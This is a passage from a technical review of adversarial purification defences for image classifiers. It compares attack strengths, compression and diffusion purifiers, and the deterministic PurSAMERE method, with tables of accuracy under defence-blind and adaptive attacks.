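| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

At $\varepsilon = 4$ and high realism, increasing the attack from 10 to 50 steps lowered accuracy by 12.8 points, while increasing it from 100 to 400 lowered accuracy by only 1.6. A 10-step attack therefore makes this defence look almost twice as robust as it is. Räber and colleagues compared a 10-step result of 35.88% for CRDR with Lee and Kim's 42.15% and called the two defences comparable. The comparison is weak because neither figure comes from a long attack.

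Realism also helps on clean images, where accuracy was 62.02% with high realism and 46.14% with low. This explains only part of the difference under attack, because after 400 steps at $\varepsilon = 4$ the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism version kept 17%.

The high-realism version appeared almost immune to a 10-step attack that did not account for the defence. On all 50,000 validation images, ResNet-50 scored 61.72% on clean images, 59.80% under attack at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 57.36% at $\varepsilon = 8$. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from compression, which also lowers accuracy on images that have not been attacked.

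Knowing the defence doesn't help an attacker who can't get useful gradients from it. With another compression model, Hyperprior, as the defence, ResNet-50 had 78.84% accuracy under white-box PGD at $\varepsilon = 4$, slightly above its 78.73% on clean images. Random numbers worked about as well as the gradients, so the gradients contained almost no useful information. The defence-blind attack, by contrast, reduced accuracy to 48.76%. When Räber and colleagues trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients instead, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

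They also noticed that white-box perturbations against compression tend to follow the edges of objects rather than spread evenly over the image. An attack that takes the purifier into account can therefore produce a different pattern from an attack on the classifier alone, even with the same perturbation budget.

### PurSAMERE: purification without randomness

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) argues that randomness makes robustness look better than it is. It cites a test in which the attacker knew the random numbers that two diffusion purifiers would use. After 20 attack steps on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$, accuracy was 16.8% for one and 4.98% for the other.

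Their own defence is deterministic. It searches near the attacked image for one that a score network can reconstruct well after adding noise. For a candidate image $x$, it minimises

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|x - \hat{x}(x + \sigma \xi)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise and $\hat{x}$ is the network's estimate of the clean image. The score network isn't perfect, so the search also avoids images whose error is low but rises sharply after a small change. It uses the same noise draws every time, and the attacker is assumed to know them.

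The search can move the image by at most a chosen L2 distance, called the radius. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8$ under 20-step attacks.

| Radius | Clean images | Defence-blind PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

The radius involves the same trade-off as the noise level in the 2021 defence. A radius of 2 is best on clean images and against the defence-blind attack, while a radius of 3 is best against the adaptive attack. With 200 smaller steps on 1,000 images, accuracy at a radius of 3 was 67.9%, so the result doesn't depend much on the number of steps.

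However, the adaptive attack on PurSAMERE used only the identity approximation. In Lee and Kim's tests, this approximation overestimated the accuracy of diffusion purifiers by tens of points. They measured 81.45% for DiffPure with it and 46.84% with better gradients. Hoang and colleagues compare PurSAMERE's 67.9% with 42.2% for DiffPure, taken from another paper, and describe both attacks as using approximate gradients of this kind. But the 42.2% is much closer to Lee and Kim's result with better gradients, so it probably comes from a stronger attack than the one used on PurSAMERE. A fair comparison would need gradients through PurSAMERE's search, or through a good substitute for it.

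### Does purification reverse the perturbation?

A defence can restore the correct label without restoring the original pixels. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that purifiers usually work this way.

They first measured how well eight purifiers protected ResNet-50 on 500 images from a 2017 ImageNet competition that the model labelled correctly without a purifier. The budget was $\varepsilon = 4$. The adaptive attack took 40 steps, with five random draws per step, and used a light diffusion purifier with three denoising steps as a stand-in for all eight. The table shows the percentage of images that ResNet-50 mislabelled after purification.

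| Purifier | Clean images | Defence-blind PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0 | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 91.2 |

The defence-blind attack hardly raised the error rate for four of the five diffusion purifiers (the last five rows). Under the adaptive attack, the average error rate over all eight purifiers rose from 16.5% to 79.5%. Without a purifier, the adaptive images fooled ResNet-50 87.6% of the time, compared with 100% for ordinary PGD images. Xu and colleagues' attacks tuned to photographed prints had a similar weakness.

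To see what the purifiers do to small changes, Wang and colleagues added five random patterns to each image, raising or lowering every pixel value by 16 levels. They compared the purified results with the purified clean image and sorted the pixel values into three groups:

- purified, if the output changed by no more than 2 levels for all five patterns;
- smooth, if it changed by more than 2 levels in the same direction every time, although the added changes went both ways;
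- sensitive, in all other cases.

The result maps had more smooth locations than purified ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths it or redirects it into a consistent change.

This evidence is indirect because the added patterns were random, and a purifier may treat adversarial patterns differently. The comparison was with the purified clean image, so even a "purified" value may differ from the original.

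The purifier's own randomness may also produce some smooth locations. If the added patterns had no effect, the output for the clean image and the outputs for the five patterns, each averaged over ten runs, would differ only by chance. The clean output would be the highest or lowest of the six a third of the time, and all five differences would then have the same sign. Many of these differences would be too small to count, but the number of smooth locations for diffusion purifiers could still be too high. The mean filter and JPEG have no such randomness.

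The PurSAMERE results support the same conclusion as the maps. Increasing the search radius from 2 to 3 raised accuracy under the adaptive attack by 21 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points. A perturbation at $\varepsilon = 8$ has an L2 size of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10, so the original image always lies within a radius of 2, and a larger radius would bring no benefit if the search returned to the original. This suggests that the defence works by moving images to other places that the classifier labels more reliably.
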